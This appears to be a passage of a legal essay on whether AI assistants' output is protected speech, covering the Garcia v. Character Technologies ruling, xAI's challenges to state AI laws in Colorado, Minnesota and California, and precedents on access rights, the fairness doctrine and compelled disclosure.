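Justice Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody* shows how output might lose protection even if developers sometimes speak. She imagined a platform whose staff decide to remove posts that take some position on public health, and write an algorithm to find them. She thought the First Amendment would protect those removals even if no person checked each one, because the algorithm would only carry out the staff's decision. But the owners might "hand the reins to an AI tool" and ask it to remove hateful content, with a large language model determining what is hateful. Barrett asked, but did not answer, whether a human being with First Amendment rights would then have made an expressive choice.

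Her example is a model that deletes people's posts, and an assistant that writes its own text is arguably even further from a human decision. But her distinction doesn't treat all AI output the same way. A developer with a detailed policy on how its assistant should discuss abortion would be in a stronger position than one that only told the model to be fair. Oddly, developers could then gain protection by making their assistants more opinionated.

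### *Garcia* and the rulings since

Judge Anne Conway, of the federal district court in Orlando, considered the question in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play characters. In February 2024, Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself after months of intimate conversations with chatbots modelled on characters from *Game of Thrones*. Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google, arguing among other things that the app was a defective product. The company asked Conway to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. It compared its chatbots to video games and social media, and relied heavily on its users' right to receive what the chatbots produced.

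In May 2025 Conway let most of the claims proceed. She agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but said it first had to show that they were receiving speech. She wrote that the company had listed other protected media without explaining why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) calls that line contrary to law and logic.

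Conway decided less than either side sometimes suggests. As Lyons notes, she said only that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech at that stage, when a judge asks whether the plaintiff's allegations, if true, would support a claim. She could have changed her mind on a fuller record. She also treated the app as a product only so far as Garcia's claims concerned defects in its design, such as a failure to check users' ages, and not the ideas or expressions in it. That distinction is much less useful to a state that wants to prescribe what an assistant tells people than to one that wants to regulate how an app works, because a law prescribing what an assistant says is about the ideas.

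The parties settled in January 2026, before Conway revisited the question. A trial judge's preliminary ruling does not bind other courts. In July 2026, Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI Have Speech Rights?* reported that courts had still given no definitive guidance, and that a suit alleging ChatGPT helped the gunman in a university mass shooting was at an early stage.

A later Minnesota case came close to the issue, but the court did not address it. The state banned AI tools that "nudify" people by adding realistic intimate body parts to pictures that did not show them, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on July 27, 2026, five days before the law took effect, calling it an unconstitutional content-based restriction. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the court refused on September 4 to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months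 to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. The judge did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win on its First Amendment claim, and the company appealed the same day.

Minnesota claimed that a generated image is nobody's speech. It also argued that its law was narrowly tailored to stop the spread of nonconsensual sexual imagery, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk’s xAI loses Court Bid To Block Minnesota's AI ‘Nudification’ Ban* (2026). Narrow tailoring matters only if a court decides that the First Amendment applies, so the state was preparing for that possibility.

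### Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination

The product view is harder to apply when a law regulates what a system does to people but the developer says the law also changes the content of the system's output. xAI made that claim in its suit against Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser.

Colorado passed the law, SB 24-205, in May 2024. It imposed a duty of reasonable care on developers of high-risk systems and on businesses that used them, such as lenders and employers. Both also had to disclose information about things like training data and foreseeable risks, according to Chambers' *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law*.

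On April 9, 2026, less than three months before Colorado's AI law was due to take effect, xAI asked a federal court to block it. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* reports that the company made six constitutional claims. xAI said it had built Grok to follow evidence and reason "without regard to political correctness", and argued that complying would force it to change Grok's training data, instructions and answers to suit the state. Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State’s AI Act* (2026) quotes its allegation that Colorado wanted to "embed the State's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems".

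The Justice Department (2026) moved to join the suit about two weeks later, arguing instead from the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. Colorado's law required companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact, where a practice that looks neutral leaves one race or sex worse off. The department argued that the state was violating equal protection by imposing that duty while exempting discrimination meant to advance diversity or redress past wrongs. This argument doesn't depend on whether a model's output is speech, so Colorado could have lost even if it had persuaded the court that Grok is a product. But the argument would not help a developer resist the example statute, which doesn't sort people by race or sex.

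No judge has ruled on either theory. Weiser, xAI and the Justice Department jointly asked the court to suspend the deadlines in the case, and Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung agreed on April 27. According to Bloomberg Law's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026), under his order the state would not penalise violations that occurred up to 14 days after a decision on xAI's planned request for an injunction. *Colorado AI law in flux*, by the law firm McDermott, accurately describes this as a court blocking enforcement, but the state had consented, so the order does not indicate how strong xAI's case is.

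Colorado then replaced the law with SB 26-189, signed on May 14, which dropped the focus on high-risk systems and the heavier governance duties in favour of notices to consumers, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* says that the change removed many of the provisions xAI had challenged and may make some or all of its claims moot, leaving nothing for the court to decide on them. Chung's order had given xAI 28 days after final rules or a replacement law to seek an injunction and, if necessary, amend its complaint, according to the National Law Review. Public reports show no ruling on the company's claims since then. In July, Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that a new federal proposal singled out the old law even though Colorado had already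 repealed it.

### When a decision becomes an opinion

Anti-discrimination law has always affected some speech. When the Supreme Court upheld the law that made law schools admit military recruiters, it observed that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring is still a law about hiring, even though it will require an employer to take down a sign reading "White Applicants Only".

Much of what Colorado regulated looks similar. If a bank's system gives lower scores to qualified applicants from one group, the harm is that they don't get the loan, and it would be the same if nobody ever read the scores. A state can order the lender to stop without requiring anyone to say that the old scores were wrong. The lender may still believe they were right and publish an article saying so.

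xAI's argument is stronger for a general-purpose model. Suppose an employer uses Grok to rank job applications, and xAI can make the rankings fair only by retraining the whole model. The retraining might also change what Grok tells an ordinary user who asks whether affirmative action is just. But that user's question would not itself have come under the duty, because no decision about anybody depends on the answer. xAI would have to show that it couldn't solve the problem more narrowly, perhaps with a separate version for employers. If it could, the effect on Grok's opinions would come from the company's choice of method more than from the law.

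SB 24-205 came closer to regulating opinions in its exclusion for chatbots that only give information and answer questions. The exclusion applied only if the chatbot had a use policy prohibiting "discriminatory or harmful" content. Officials would have had to judge whether the policy was good enough, and so, indirectly, which statements count as discriminatory. xAI had a better case against that condition than against the rules for lenders and employers.

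A duty to avoid discriminatory decisions becomes a duty about opinions when officials have to judge a developer's compliance by what its system tells people rather than by how it treated them. AEI's *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability* similarly argues that laws aimed at a chatbot's message should face strict scrutiny.

Salib denies that AI output is protected speech, but he is still cautious about laws that target biased output. He notes that the Supreme Court let Wisconsin punish assaults more severely when bias motivated them, because assault is conduct and such assaults do more harm. By analogy, a state might single out biased output for the injuries it causes. But he warns that rules aimed specifically at racist output may look like viewpoint discrimination, and suggests requiring AI decisions to be fair and accurate in many respects, not just race. Colorado's exemption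 for systems that promote diversity instead wrote a disputed position about fairness into the law.

### Could a state then dictate any answer?

The main objection to the product view is that it would permit too much government control over what assistants say. If nobody is speaking, a state could apparently order every assistant to praise the governor or deny that a famine is happening, and call the order a product standard. Rational-basis review is so lenient that officials could find a respectable reason for almost any order except the most blatant. They would be tempted to use this power over an assistant that millions of people consult about politics.

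Salib replies that output can fall outside the category of protected speech and still receive some First Amendment protection. Courts could treat it like the words of a foreigner abroad, who has no constitutional rights but whom Americans may want to hear. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), the Supreme Court let the government keep out a Belgian Marxist whom Stanford had invited to speak, but it expected the government to have a "legitimate and bona fide" reason. Courts could also treat output as a tool for producing speech, like a loudspeaker, and apply intermediate scrutiny. A requirement to praise the governor would fail either test, since its only purpose would be to promote the governor.

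This answers the crudest version of the objection but still leaves officials considerable discretion. The government excluded the Belgian under a law aimed at people who advocated communism, and the Court upheld the exclusion. Salib admits that *Kleindienst*, read broadly, might let a state single out a viewpoint to prevent a concrete harm, though he thinks distorting what listeners can hear to serve political orthodoxy is especially pernicious. The harder cases would not look like propaganda. For example, a state might require accurate answers about a new vaccine and appoint the person who decides what is accurate.

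Because Salib wrote his article to defend limits on dangerous output, such as instructions for chemical weapons, it largely leaves aside a further difficulty with compelled content. Those limits remove something from a product, while a law that compels content adds a message, which can violate the First Amendment even when the product carrying it isn't speech. New Hampshire could regulate the brakes on George Maynard's car, but the Supreme Court would not let the state make him display its motto on it. Salib himself separates rules about what a model generates from rules about what a company chooses to post, even in its own chat interface. A compulsory banner above every answer would fall in the second category, so proving that the model's output isn't speech would not be enough to justify it.

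### The verdict on the example statute

Courts that fully accepted the product view would uphold the example statute under rational-basis review. The statute would probably also survive Salib's more demanding tests. He would let states regulate false output if the states police "factual accuracy, not orthodoxy of opinion", and most findings about drugs and diets are at least meant to be factual. The state would find it harder to explain why the duty covers every health question, including those where a wrong answer does little harm.

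This view's weak point is compelled reproduction. Even if an assistant's ordinary answers are nobody's speech, researchers wrote the required findings and the state decided that the assistant must deliver them. A developer could accept all of Salib's argument about ordinary answers and still object, as Maynard did, to carrying a message the state had selected. *Garcia* would not help the state much either, because Conway's product ruling did not cover ideas and expressions.

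A legislature that wanted to rely on the product view would do better to regulate performance. For example, it could require that an assistant recommend a dangerous drug dose in no more than a tiny share of test conversations. The developer could then choose its own wording or have the assistant refuse to discuss doses. Such a law would have a much better chance in court, but it would not require the assistant to reproduce any findings.

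## The view that powerful information services owe the public access

Supporters of this view can accept that an AI developer is a speaker. They argue that the law may still require a company that controls much of what the public learns to carry other people's material or present more than one side. American courts have accepted versions of this argument for radio stations, cable systems and a shopping centre, but rejected it for newspapers. For AI, the argument depends largely on showing that a developer can keep people from reaching other sources, which is harder than showing that many people use its assistant.

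### Barron and the monopoly newspaper

Barron (1967) gave the argument its modern form in *Access to the Press*. He thought judges had inherited a romantic picture of free speech from the eighteenth century, when political pamphlets flourished. The owner of a city's only newspaper could keep an opinion from the public as effectively as a censor. Barron wanted monopoly newspapers to have a duty to act as a sounding board for new ideas and old grievances.

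Barron proposed two ways to create that duty. Judges could treat a monopoly newspaper as a quasi-public body, so that its refusal to print a viewpoint would count as state censorship. *Halleck* leaves almost no room for that approach today. Legislatures could also pass access laws. Florida already had one, and Barron helped represent Pat Tornillo when the Supreme Court struck it down.

Barron still argued for access in *Access Reconsidered* (2008). He complained that courts treat citizens and media conglomerates as if they had equal power to communicate. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), a case about campaign spending, the Supreme Court had called it "wholly foreign to the First Amendment" to restrict some speakers to strengthen the relative voice of others. Barron admitted that the internet had relieved much of the problem, but noted that a few sites, mostly those of established news organisations,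 still drew most of the online news audience.

His most memorable example is a train that derailed near Minot, North Dakota, in January 2002 and spilled 240,000 gallons of anhydrous ammonia, which can shut down the respiratory system. Some residents had lost power and had only transistor radios. Clear Channel owned all six of the town's commercial stations and supplied much of their content from remote studios, and the stations kept playing prerecorded music. A duty to broadcast a warning would hardly have conflicted with any opinion of Clear Channel's. The example is therefore a good argument for compelling companies to carry emergency information, but a poor guide to elections or disputed medical advice, where a company may object to the content.

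### Scarce frequencies

In November 1964 a radio station in Red Lion, Pennsylvania, broadcast the preacher Billy James Hargis attacking Fred Cook, a journalist who had written a book critical of Senator Barry Goldwater. Cook asked for free time to reply, and the station refused. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, ordered the station to give him the time.

The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the order in *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969), in an opinion by Justice Byron White that put the rights of listeners above those of broadcasters. White reasoned that because radio signals interfere with one another, if 100 people want licences and there are only ten frequencies, the government has to turn 90 away. The ten who get licences have no better constitutional claim to the airwaves than the rest, so the government may make each act as a "proxy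 or fiduciary" for its community. White added that the government could even have made several people share each frequency, and that a duty to offer some reply time was milder.

Five years later White voted for the *Miami Herald*, which needed no licence and did not stop anyone else from printing. AI developers are closer to the *Herald* on both points. One assistant's answers do not interfere with another's, and developers do not have to share a fixed set of frequencies. Advanced chips are scarce in the sense that they are expensive, as printing presses are. The Court has since refused to extend *Red Lion* even to cable television, and said that a malfunctioning market alone does not justify the lenient review it gives broadcast rules.

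### The shopping centre and the law schools

The PruneYard was a 21-acre shopping centre in Campbell, California, whose owner banned petitioning. High school students were gathering signatures in its courtyard against a United Nations resolution on Zionism when a guard told them to leave. California's highest court held that the state constitution gave them the right to stay. In *PruneYard Shopping Center v. Robins* (1980), the owner argued before the U.S. Supreme Court that the state was taking his property and making him host other people's speech.

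The owner lost on both points. Nothing suggested that orderly petitioning would reduce the value of the centre, and he could still regulate when and where it took place. Justice William Rehnquist, who had dissented in the licence plate case, also gave reasons why the owner's right to stay silent had not been violated. The centre was open to the public, so shoppers were unlikely to mistake the students' opinions for the owner's. California had not chosen the message, and the owner could put up a sign disowning it.

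Like a mall, an assistant is open to the public, and its developer could easily add a disclaimer, but people will usually take a sentence in the assistant's answer as the assistant's own. A developer that lets outside companies offer tools through its assistant is more like a mall owner. A law requiring it to admit all such companies on equal terms would have a much better chance of being upheld than a law about what the assistant itself tells people.

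The same distinction helps in applying *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), in which the Court upheld the law on military recruiters. The law withheld certain federal funds from universities that gave military recruiters less access than other employers, according to *PruneYard Shopping Center et al. v. Robins et al*, a case page from the free speech group FIRE. The schools' recruiting services had no message for the recruiters to alter. A cloud company that rents out computing power for other people's models may resemble those services, but a company that answers medical questions is less likely to.

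### Cable television and the bottleneck

The best precedent for the access view is cable television. In 1992 Congress overrode a presidential veto to require cable operators to carry local broadcast stations. Larger systems had to set aside up to a third of their channels for commercial stations that requested carriage. Congress had found that more than 60 percent of homes with televisions subscribed to cable, usually from a local monopoly, and that many could not easily switch back to an antenna. Operators also had a motive to drop local stations, because the two increasingly competed for advertising.

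In *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. FCC* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished cable operators' duty to carry broadcast stations from Florida's right of reply. The duty was content neutral because it applied regardless of what the operator had said or what the station broadcast. Viewers were used to cable carrying other people's stations and would not assume that the operator endorsed them. Most importantly for AI, the operator controlled the wire into the home and could silence a competing station with a "mere flick of the switch," whereas even a newspaper with a local monopoly cannot stop its readers from buying another paper.

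The U.S. Supreme Court therefore applied intermediate scrutiny to the law, but did not immediately uphold it. Four justices wanted proof that local stations were in real danger and that the law would help, and the case went back to a lower court. Another eighteen months of work there produced tens of thousands of pages of evidence. In *Turner Broadcasting System v. FCC* (1997), five justices upheld the law. Stations had gained 5,880 channels because of it, about 1.2 percent of all cable channels, and most operators had not had to add any. The majority deferred to Congress's predictions because substantial evidence supported them, even though other evidence contradicted them.

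A legislature could therefore regulate before the harm was complete, but it would need evidence about the particular market, not just a general fear of large AI companies.

### Where is the bottleneck in AI?

The assistant itself is a weak candidate, though the most obvious one. Someone who dislikes ChatGPT's answer can ask Claude, Gemini or Grok, or look it up without using AI. Some developers also publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that others can run copies. A developer cannot switch off a copy that is already on someone else's computer. Even a developer with a very large market share would be closer to the monopoly newspaper than to the cable company, as long as its users could still reach the alternatives.

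Defenders of access can reply that people don't necessarily use the alternatives available to them. Barron made this argument about the internet, and social media gives it some support. Brown quotes an estimate that the top 1 percent of authors on Twitter received 80 percent of views. People may stay with the assistant that comes with their phone, or the one that remembers their earlier conversations. These habits could greatly affect public debate. Still, the *Turner* majority relied on physical control of a pathway, and a court would have to stretch that reasoning considerably to cover users who could switch assistants but don't.

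Some narrower bottlenecks are more plausible. A phone maker might allow only its own assistant to answer spoken questions, or a school might block every assistant except the one it pays for. The problem in those cases is that rival assistants are excluded, and the simplest remedy is to make the company or school allow them, without regulating what any assistant says.

The closest parallel to cable may concern publishers rather than users. Suppose most readers came to news through assistants with search tools, and a developer left local newspapers out of its index while competing with them for advertising. The newspapers would depend on the developer much as local stations depended on cable. A rule requiring the developer to index all of them, whatever their politics, could plausibly receive intermediate scrutiny. The state would still have to show that developers were excluding newspapers,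 that the exclusions threatened the papers' survival, and that indexing would help, though it would do very little for a paper the assistant never used.

### Carrying a text inside an answer

That last problem doesn't arise in cable, because an operator transmits the channels it has chosen continuously and unedited. An assistant reads several documents and writes something new, so a must-carry rule for answers would have to specify what counts as carrying a document. Every possible definition has drawbacks.

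A link would leave the developer's answer unchanged, but many users would never open it. A verbatim extract in a labelled box would be closer to a cable channel, since the reader could see who wrote it. A spoken assistant cannot show a box, so it would have to read the extract aloud in the voice it uses for everything else. If the law instead let the model paraphrase, the developer would be writing the required passage itself. To prevent misleading summaries, a regulator would have to judge the wording, which would bring back the official control over answers that carriage was supposed to avoid.

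Even the labelled box would affect the answer around it. If the box recommended a treatment that the assistant had just advised against, a sensible developer would want the assistant to explain the conflict. In *Turner*, the majority thought must-carry rules would not make cable operators change their own messages in response to the stations. Pacific Gas and Electric won its case partly because it would have felt obliged to respond to the consumer group. A developer whose assistant discusses the same subject as the required text, in the same conversation, is in Pacific Gas and Electric's position.

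### Common carriers

Telephone companies must connect callers whatever their opinions, and few people think this violates the companies' freedom of speech. Justice Clarence Thomas suggested extending that treatment to online platforms in a 2021 case about Donald Trump's practice of blocking critics on Twitter. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Biden v. Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University* explains that the Supreme Court set aside the ruling against Trump as moot after Joe Biden became president. Thomas agreed, but wrote separately that there was "a fair argument" for regulating some platforms in the same way as common carriers such as telephone companies. He thought that, because such rules have a long history, a new one might not face heightened scrutiny, especially if the company remained free to speak and did not have to endorse what it carried.

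Justice Thomas's opinion is not binding. Goldman, in *Deconstructing Justice Thomas' Pro-Censorship Statement in Knight First Amendment v. Trump*, objects that he strayed far from the case before him. The opinion is also less sweeping than some of its admirers suggest. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Thomas Suggests Rethinking Legal Status of Digital Platforms* reads him as saying that legislatures might be able to make platforms common carriers, since existing law mostly does not treat them that way. *Moody* has since made it harder for legislatures to impose that status on curated feeds.

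Thomas cited Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's partial dissent, which he had joined in part, from the first *Turner* case. O'Connor objected to a law that favoured broadcasters over other programmers. Common carriage in her sense would mean treating everyone equally, without giving priority to the sources a legislature prefers.

If AI developers were treated as common carriers, the people they had to serve would most naturally be their users. A legislature might forbid a developer to close a campaign group's accounts because of its politics, just as a telephone company cannot cut the group off for that reason. But a telephone company only has to connect calls, not answer callers' questions, and a duty to serve everyone equally does little to settle what an assistant should tell them. The argument for treating developers as carriers is therefore strongest for access to the service and weakest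 for the assistant's answers, and most proposals to compel content are about the answers.

### Duties of neutrality

Some philosophers make a moral argument that does not depend on these precedents. Matthew Kramer (2021), whom Brown quotes, thinks the large social media platforms have become public forums. In his view, the owners may shut the platforms down, but while they run them they must respect freedom of expression and its requirements of neutrality. Chris Bousquet (2025) argues that a platform that moderates by viewpoint denies its users an equal opportunity for political influence.

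Brown questions how far such duties go. Democracy requires that citizens have a real chance to influence politics in society at large, and they might have that chance without a large audience on any particular platform. Brown would rather see governments limit platforms' size or fund a variety of public forums than choose the platforms' algorithms.

Both arguments are somewhat weaker when the service is a chatbot. Kramer's forum is a place where people address one another, but someone talking privately to an assistant is not trying to reach an audience, and a researcher whose paper the assistant leaves out can still publish it. Bousquet's complaint is about silenced users, and a chatbot does not obviously silence anyone. The worry about equal influence still applies in a different form, because a company whose assistant answers political questions for millions of people may have far more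 influence than any citizen.

That worry is better put in terms of the right to information. Marciel (2023), whom Brown also discusses, bases that right partly on people's interest in their fellow citizens being well informed, since everyone lives with the policies that result. On one reading, this could justify requiring private media to present different views fairly. This argument fits assistants better than Kramer's does, and would apply even if users were content with what they got.

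Evidence that assistants can change people's political opinions would strengthen this moral case, particularly if the effects were large, lasted for months and occurred in ordinary use, but it could weaken the legal case. The majority in *Turner* read *Buckley* as a case about a law aimed at the effect of speech on its audience, and said that such laws need strict scrutiny. A state that defended a balance rule by showing how persuasive assistants are would be admitting that its rule had that kind of aim. It would also be proposing to use the same persuasive assistants to deliver material that the state required.

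### Who would get the access?

Any right of access must specify who holds it. In *CBS v. Democratic National Committee* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to order broadcasters to sell airtime to opponents of the Vietnam War who wanted to present their views. Such an order might have let wealthy groups monopolise the time, and the FCC would have had to decide case by case who should be heard. An AI assistant that had to accept paid messages from anyone would face the same risk of domination by wealthy groups. If it instead had to accept deserving messages, someone would have to decide which ones qualified.

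Narrower rights of access have been more successful. Broadcasters who give or sell time to one candidate must offer equivalent time to that candidate's opponents. In 1981 the Court also upheld a rule giving candidates for federal office "reasonable access" to the airwaves. As Barron points out, Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote both this opinion and *Tornillo*. The Court stressed that the right was limited. A similar rule might let each candidate on a ballot supply a short statement for an assistant to show voters who ask about the race. Officials would not have to decide which candidates' views were worth hearing, but the rule would still face *Tornillo* because assistants don't depend on scarce frequencies.

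### What happened to the fairness doctrine

For almost forty years, the United States imposed a broader duty of balance on broadcasters, known as the fairness doctrine. The FCC had at first forbidden broadcasters to editorialise. In 1949 it let them do so, on condition that they covered controversial public issues and gave a fair hearing to contrasting views. Stations had to provide balance over time, but they did not have to match every statement with its opposite. *Red Lion* concerned only the doctrine's rules on personal attacks and political endorsements, but the Court's reasoning plainly supported the rest of it.

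Supporters have a strong example in WLBT, a television station in Jackson, Mississippi, whose managers promoted segregation and censored news of the civil rights movement. Many of the station's viewers were black, and few of them could have started a rival channel, so there was good reason to put the audience's rights ahead of the owner's. In 1969 a federal appeals court directed the FCC to take away the station's licence.

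Ordinary enforcement was much weaker. Under the personal attack rules, a station had to notify the person attacked, supply a transcript and offer free airtime. According to Barron, people seldom invoked the rules and usually lost when they did, because the FCC tended to find that the broadcast had not concerned an issue of public importance. He describes the agency as slow and sometimes hostile to its own doctrine. He still believes the rules made broadcasting more civil, which is possible but hard to verify.

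Opponents say governments used the doctrine to silence critics, and they have good evidence. Bill Ruder, an assistant secretary of commerce under President Kennedy, acknowledged a strategy to "challenge and harass" right-wing broadcasters until they found it too expensive to continue. A former FCC staff member advised the Democratic National Committee that small stations would start dropping conservative programmes if they kept facing demands for free time. The committee also helped with Cook's legal costs in *Red Lion*. When the justices in that case called the danger of self-censorship "at best speculative", they did not know that some of the people behind such complaints were counting on stations to censor themselves.

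Both parties were tempted to use the fairness doctrine for political advantage. Mark Fowler, who led the FCC under President Reagan, recalled that White House staff wanted to keep the doctrine because they thought it protected Reagan from the three big television networks. Reagan nonetheless vetoed a bill in 1987 that would have written the doctrine into law. The FCC abolished the doctrine that August, arguing that it discouraged stations from covering controversial issues.

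Rush Limbaugh's conservative talk show went national the following year. The growth of talk radio fits both the FCC's claim that the doctrine had been suppressing controversy and the supporters' fear that without it stations would offer only one side. The repeal wasn't the only cause, since Limbaugh's syndicator gave stations the programme free in return for advertising time. But both sides seem to have been partly right, and a rule that promotes either argument or balance may reduce the other.

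A fairness doctrine for AI would be easier to abuse than the one for broadcasting. Anyone who wanted to harass a radio station had to listen to its programmes and wait for an offence, whereas a campaign group could send an assistant thousands of prompts overnight and file complaints about the worst answers. Large developers could afford to respond, but a small one might have its assistant avoid politics altogether. The FCC dealt with timid stations by insisting that they cover public issues. An equivalent order would force a developer to have its assistant discuss subjects the developer had decided to avoid.

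### Applying the view to the example statute

The access view offers sympathetic reasons for the example statute but little legal support. Unlike the broadcasters in *Red Lion*, AI developers do not use scarce frequencies. *PruneYard* and *FAIR* protect visitors whose presence does not change what the host expresses, whereas the required findings would appear in the middle of an answer on the same subject. Under *Turner* the state would need to show that the developer controls a bottleneck, but patients can consult another assistant, a library or a doctor. The statute also is not content neutral, unlike the cable law in *Turner*.

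A legislature could get closer to *Turner* by requiring large assistants with search tools to index every lawful publisher that asks, on equal terms. This would benefit medical journals and newspapers, but also some publishers of quack remedies. A neutral rule has to include them, so people who support the example statute because they want better health advice may not want one. If the state excluded the quacks, it would be choosing among sources by what they publish, and strict scrutiny would probably apply again.

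## The view that developers may be made to publish facts about their models

People who hold this view think a state may be able to require AI developers to publish facts about their models, such as what data went into a model or how the developer tests it, even if the state cannot dictate the model's answers. They would treat developers like food companies, which have to print ingredients on their packets, a list that few shoppers mistake for the company's opinion.

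American courts accept duties to publish facts more readily than any other compelled content. Since 2018, though, judges have become stricter about what counts as a fact, and xAI is now asking a federal appeals court to narrow the category much further.

### How courts would test an ingredient label

The tests for such requirements come from two Supreme Court decisions about advertising. In *Central Hudson* (1980), New York had banned electric utilities from advertising that encouraged people to use more electricity. The Court agreed that saving energy was a substantial interest but struck down the ban, partly because it also covered advertisements for efficient appliances. Under the resulting test, a form of intermediate scrutiny, a rule on commercial speech must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.

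*Zauderer* (1985) involved an Ohio lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost. The Court let Ohio discipline him for not mentioning that they might still owe court costs. It reasoned that the Constitution protects advertising mainly because the information is useful to customers, so an advertiser has only a "minimal" interest in withholding facts. Under the *Zauderer* test, a state may therefore compel disclosure of "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the requirement is reasonably related to a substantial government interest and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome.

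Suppose a state orders jam makers to print the sugar content on every jar. The state would almost certainly win under the *Zauderer* test, because nobody disputes the figure, shoppers can use it and it takes up one line. It would probably win under *Central Hudson* too, but it would have to answer arguments that shoppers ignore labels or that a figure on the jam maker's website would do. Under strict scrutiny the requirement might well fail, because the state could publish the sugar contents itself. If the jar instead had to say "too sweet for children", the state might lose even under the lenient *Zauderer* test, because those words are a judgement about the figure.

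Judges disagree about which test to use. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe a broad reading under which the *Zauderer* test covers compelled commercial disclosures generally. Courts have applied it to cigarette warnings, country-of-origin labels on meat and disclosures of why companies buy back their own shares. Other courts treat it as an exception to *Central Hudson*. A minority of judges would use it only to correct misleading advertising, which would leave a requirement to list sugar on jam labels open to challenge, since omitting the sugar content hasn't misled anyone.

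### True statements that fail the test

*National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (2018), or *NIFLA*, which the Supreme Court later cited in *Chiles*, concerned California pregnancy clinics run by opponents of abortion. The state required the licensed clinics to post a notice that it offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The notice was true, but the Court refused, by five votes to four, to apply the Zauderer test, because the notice described the state's services instead of the clinics' own and because abortion is "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic".

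The law in NIFLA v. Becerra required unlicensed clinics to disclose that they were unlicensed, in some places in as many as 13 languages. The Supreme Court found this too heavy a burden, given how little evidence the state had that the problem existed. But the majority said it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings or the disclosure of uncontroversial facts about commercial products, so requiring a label on a jar of jam is presumably still constitutional.

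The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, set a further limit in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). California had required large social media companies to report how they dealt with hate speech, racism, misinformation and radicalisation. A lower court allowed the law under the Zauderer test, but the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny and blocked it. The judges accepted that a platform's existing terms of service might be commercial speech, but said the reports would make companies reveal opinions on controversial subjects in categories the state had chosen. In another case, the same court blocked a requirement that online businesses report the risks their products posed to children, because the businesses would have had to give opinions about which content was harmful.

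These rulings still allow laws that require a good deal of disclosure about AI. A developer can publish its existing instructions on diet questions without taking any new position, but it would have to decide what "medical misinformation" covers before it could report how it handles it.

### California's training data law

California's AB 2013 took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians, free or for money, to post a "high-level summary" of the data used to develop it, but does not regulate what the system tells its users. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* lists the twelve topics the summary must address, including who owns the datasets, roughly how many data points they contain, whether they include copyrighted material or personal information, and when the developer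 collected them. Two topics require some explanation: how the data serves the system's purpose, and why the developer cleaned or altered it.

The law applies to systems released as far back as January 2022. It exempts some security, aviation and defence systems, and it sets no penalty of its own. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, expects the state to enforce it through its general unfair competition statute.

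OpenAI and Anthropic have posted summaries of their training data. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), from the newsletter Popular AI, OpenAI's summary groups the data for all its systems under broad headings such as public material, data from partners and information from users. An illustrator who wants to know whether a model trained on one of their drawings might find a source worth checking, but not a searchable list of works.

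xAI sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect. It argued that California was forcing it to speak, taking its property and enforcing a law too vague to follow.

### xAI's case for silence

xAI made its speech argument most vividly in a different case. Oregon makes drug manufacturers report how and why they set their prices, and the Ninth Circuit upheld that duty as a regulation of commercial speech. When the manufacturers asked the Supreme Court to review the ruling, xAI supported them as a friend of the court, an outsider who files a brief to advise the judges. *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026) argues that the right to silence covers facts as well as opinions, and that commercial speech is only speech that proposes a transaction. By that reasoning, a company that keeps quiet about its training data is not proposing a transaction, so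 a law that makes it disclose that information compels speech and must pass strict scrutiny.

Critics' best point is that the Ninth Circuit's approach seems to have no limit. Almost any fact about a company might influence some customer, so under this approach a state could apparently make Hermès disclose how it decides who gets to buy a Birkin bag, or make Goldman Sachs disclose how many hours its junior bankers work.

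The property claim comes from the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government from taking private property without compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property and that the government may owe compensation if it discloses them after promising confidentiality. A federal appeals court in Boston later let tobacco companies keep their ingredients secret from a state that wanted to publish them. That decision is a problem for those who defend AB 2013 by comparing it to an ingredient label.

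How much of a developer's trade secrets AB 2013 takes depends on how much detail it requires. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) explains that a company can more easily claim secrecy for a specific recipe than for a general description, because a general description gives competitors less to copy. Sokhansanj thinks xAI's takings claim is helped by the law's retroactivity, since xAI built some models before it had any notice of the duty to publish. He also thinks the claim would weaken considerably if California accepted summaries as general as OpenAI's. xAI argues that rivals could learn what data to collect from even a partial account of its sources.

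### Judge Bernal's ruling

On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal district court in central California refused to suspend the law while the case proceeds. He decided that the law probably regulates commercial speech, because the summaries help people choose between competing models. He wrote that someone who wants medical information might check whether a model was trained on medical or scientific data, and that there is "nothing political" about that.

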